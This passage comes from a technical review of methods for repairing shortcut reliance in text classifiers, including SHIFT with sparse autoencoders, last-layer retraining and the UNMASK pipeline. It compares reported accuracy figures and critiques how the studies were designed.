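This is a large improvement on a problem that most repairs fail to fix. But Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as working even when the developer doesn't know the unintended signal in advance, and the experiment doesn't test that. They judged the features themselves, after building a dataset in which gender was the shortcut. People who didn't know this might have kept some of the 55 features. The autoencoders also leave 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's vectors unexplained, and the person judging wouldn't see a shortcut in that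 remainder.

Most later work has taken the human out. *SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for autoencoders, with the score

S = (accuracy after disabling features − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

Training on balanced data gives 93.0% accuracy on the biographies, so SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the benchmark to evaluate combinations of autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses it on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and finds that a different way of training autoencoders consistently beats the standard one on Pythia. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improves SHIFT itself by using autoencoders specialised in a narrower subject.

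These studies disable the features that best predict the unwanted signal or contribute most to it, and finding those features requires texts labelled for that signal. The results show whether gender is encoded in separate features that software can remove cleanly, but not whether a person could recognise an unknown fault from the features.

The features may also be too unstable to base a repair on. An autoencoder trained from a different random seed learns different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched the features of two autoencoders for image models and removed each feature in a pair in turn. The two removals had nearly the same effect for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model layer and the number of features. If text models behave similarly, a developer who retrains the autoencoder will have to judge the features again.

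### Retraining only the last layer

The repair that changes the classifier least relies on a finding by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where 95% of the birds had the expected background, water or land. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% because the classifier relied on the background, but it rose to 93.7% when they put the same birds on plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds well but gave the background too much weight.

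Deep Feature Reweighting therefore retrains only the network's last layer. Suppose a sentiment classifier represents "a dull, clumsy movie" with two features, −2 for criticism and 1 for the presence of "movie", and its last layer weights these by 1 and 3. The score is −2 + 3 = 1, so the classifier wrongly labels the review positive. Retraining the last layer on texts in which "movie" is unrelated to the label would bring the word's weight close to 0, and the score would then be about −2.

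Such texts have to come in equal numbers from every group, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) also stresses. In the earlier invented collection of film reviews, the damaged training data contain 22 positive reviews with "movie" and no negative ones. The developer can't balance the groups by selecting from these data, and first has to find or write roughly 22 negative reviews with "movie". This is still far less work than labelling a new training set.

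The method fails if the network never learned the right evidence or lost it before the last layer. In tests with artificial images, Kirichenko and colleagues could not fully recover the intended feature when the shortcut predicted the label perfectly and was much simpler. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard useful information in their later layers, and that retraining on features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy.

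### Finding the groups automatically

Someone still has to know which groups to balance. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to work this out without attribution scores and without human labels for the groups. It has five stages:

1. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns with a line of code for each, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. For CivilComments, this produced 1,695 proposals, of which 223 remained after the software removed duplicates and faulty code.
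2. A statistical test keeps patterns that occur with one label unusually often, and repeats the test on texts held back for this purpose. The ten best go forward.
3. A screening test looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label there more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern goes forward.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of texts without changing the correct label. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the associated label drops significantly, by more than 3 points on average.
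5. The lines of code divide the training data into groups, and the software retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group.

One run of the discovery and editing stages on MNLI cost about $10 in language model fees. It led to the result described earlier, that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

The pattern neither model seemed to use, an absolute word such as "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other, may be a shortcut after all. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing two of the patterns that passed the test. It failed because the test had only 27 rewritten pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting the effect they measured.

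For CivilComments they calculate worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. The repair raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%, while its overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. The UNMASK figure varied by about two points between training runs, so it is best treated as equal to theirs. Matching it is still a good result, because labelling eight identities by hand is expensive. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose even more, from 55.66% to 72.12%.

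To find out what the elaborate search contributes, Ravuru and Srivastava replaced it with simpler ones and kept the repair the same:

| How the patterns were found | BERT's worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No repair | 58.97 ± 1.32 |
| Ten words most strongly tied to a label | 64.80 ± 6.91 |
| The same kind of words, after UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.19 ± 0.85 |
| Language-model proposals without any tests | 65.10 ± 4.21 |
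| UNMASK | 71.84 ± 1.94 |

Using word statistics alone gave 9.2 points of the 12.9-point gain. This is surprising because the ten words most strongly tied to a label were all insults, and none named an identity. A likely reason is that most comments are not toxic, so balancing almost any set of groups also gives the classifier more toxic comments to learn from. Before the repair, the classifier did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians. Balancing only the two labels would show how much of the gain comes from having more toxic comments.

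Word statistics, the simpler search, did better than UNMASK when the repair method was a product of experts. This method trains a small model on only the suspected patterns, then trains the main classifier to account for what the small model can't. Worst-group accuracy was 69.34% with word statistics and 65.96% with UNMASK. UNMASK's version was more accurate on all eight groups of non-toxic comments and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that it suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly, which prevents false alarms but misses more real abuse. Worst-group accuracy depends on a single group, and the average over all 16 groups differed by less than a percentage point.

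The choice of repair also depends on the task. On MNLI, retraining only the last layer lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.07% to 37.93%, while a product of experts raised it to 71.26%.

### What the edits can and can't reveal

UNMASK found no exploited shortcuts in the film-review classifiers, but its editing test could hardly have found any among words of praise. Suppose the pattern is "excellent", "fantastic" or "amazing", and the text is "an excellent film with fantastic acting". GPT-4o has to remove these words and keep the review positive, so it has to substitute other praise. The classifier can then stay confident even if its original prediction depended mainly on "excellent". The average drop was 0.7 points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST-2. The test shows that BERT doesn't need these words when other praise is present, but it can't establish Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that the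 words are correlations the models have learned to ignore.

The same edit would work well for "movie", because "film" preserves the sentiment without replacing one piece of legitimate evidence with another.

Toxicity raises the opposite problem, because UNMASK counts derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a shortcut, although an insult is good evidence that a comment is toxic. This pattern had the largest effect on CivilComments, where removing the words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. If the rewritten comments are still toxic, the classifier has a weakness, but teaching it to discount insults may not be the right fix. A person has to decide which patterns are faults, and the pipeline has no step for that.

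The edits seem sound, since a graduate-level reviewer judged that 94 of 100 kept the correct label. However, when several patterns occur in one text, GPT-4o normally removes them together, so the measured drop may overstate each pattern's effect.

UNMASK can only handle patterns that a line of code can express, which excludes topic, style and most shortcuts that depend on meaning. It also can't handle some simple shortcuts, because its screening stage needs texts in which the pattern points to the wrong label. The planted "movie" bug leaves no such texts in the training data, so UNMASK would have nothing to screen and no way to balance the groups afterwards unless the developer added some.

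### Repairs with and without explanations

To show that explanations improve repair, a study has to compare repairs made with and without them, and few do. The FIND experiments compare each repaired network only with the original. They don't test disabling the same number of features at random, or deleting names from the newsgroup posts. Lee and colleagues, and Ferreira and colleagues, compare their penalties with ordinary training, which shows whether the penalty helps but not whether another repair would have helped more.

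Marks and colleagues provide the most informative comparison, on the biographies:

| Classifier | What it needs | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One-sided training data | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept-based classifier | A set of concepts | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons disabled by their effect on gender | Balanced, labelled texts | 75.5% | 41.5% |
| 55 autoencoder features disabled by their effect on gender | Balanced, labelled texts | 88.5% | 62.9% |
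| SHIFT | Judgements on 67 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | Judgements on 67 features | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | Balanced, labelled texts | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The concept-based classifier uses only how closely a text matches each of a set of concepts. Of the methods compared here, it is the closest to a repair made without explanations of the original classifier, and SHIFT beat it by 8.3 points before further training. SHIFT also beat an automatic choice of 55 features, ranked by their effect on gender, by 13.1 points, although that choice used labels that SHIFT didn't have. So in this one experiment, the human judgements contributed something that the ranking did not.

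The last row shows that ordinary training on balanced, labelled texts did slightly better than SHIFT, without requiring anyone to inspect features. Explanations are therefore most useful when such texts don't exist.

UNMASK provides evidence on the narrower question of whether it helps to know that the classifier really uses a pattern. When the repair used all ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 70.67%. Dropping the one pattern that failed the stricter editing test, which removes a single pattern at a time, raised it to 71.84%. This 1.2-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, and RoBERTa showed no consistent benefit. But nine of the ten patterns passed the editing test, so it had little chance to make a difference. It would matter more in a dataset where most suspicious patterns were harmless.

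None of these studies compares two groups of developers who have the same broken classifier and the same repair tool, with explanations for only one group. Even the SHIFT comparison leaves out the easiest alternative. Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on gender can replace the pronouns and first names in the biographies and retrain it, without an autoencoder or balanced data. Marks and colleagues did not test whether SHIFT does better than that.
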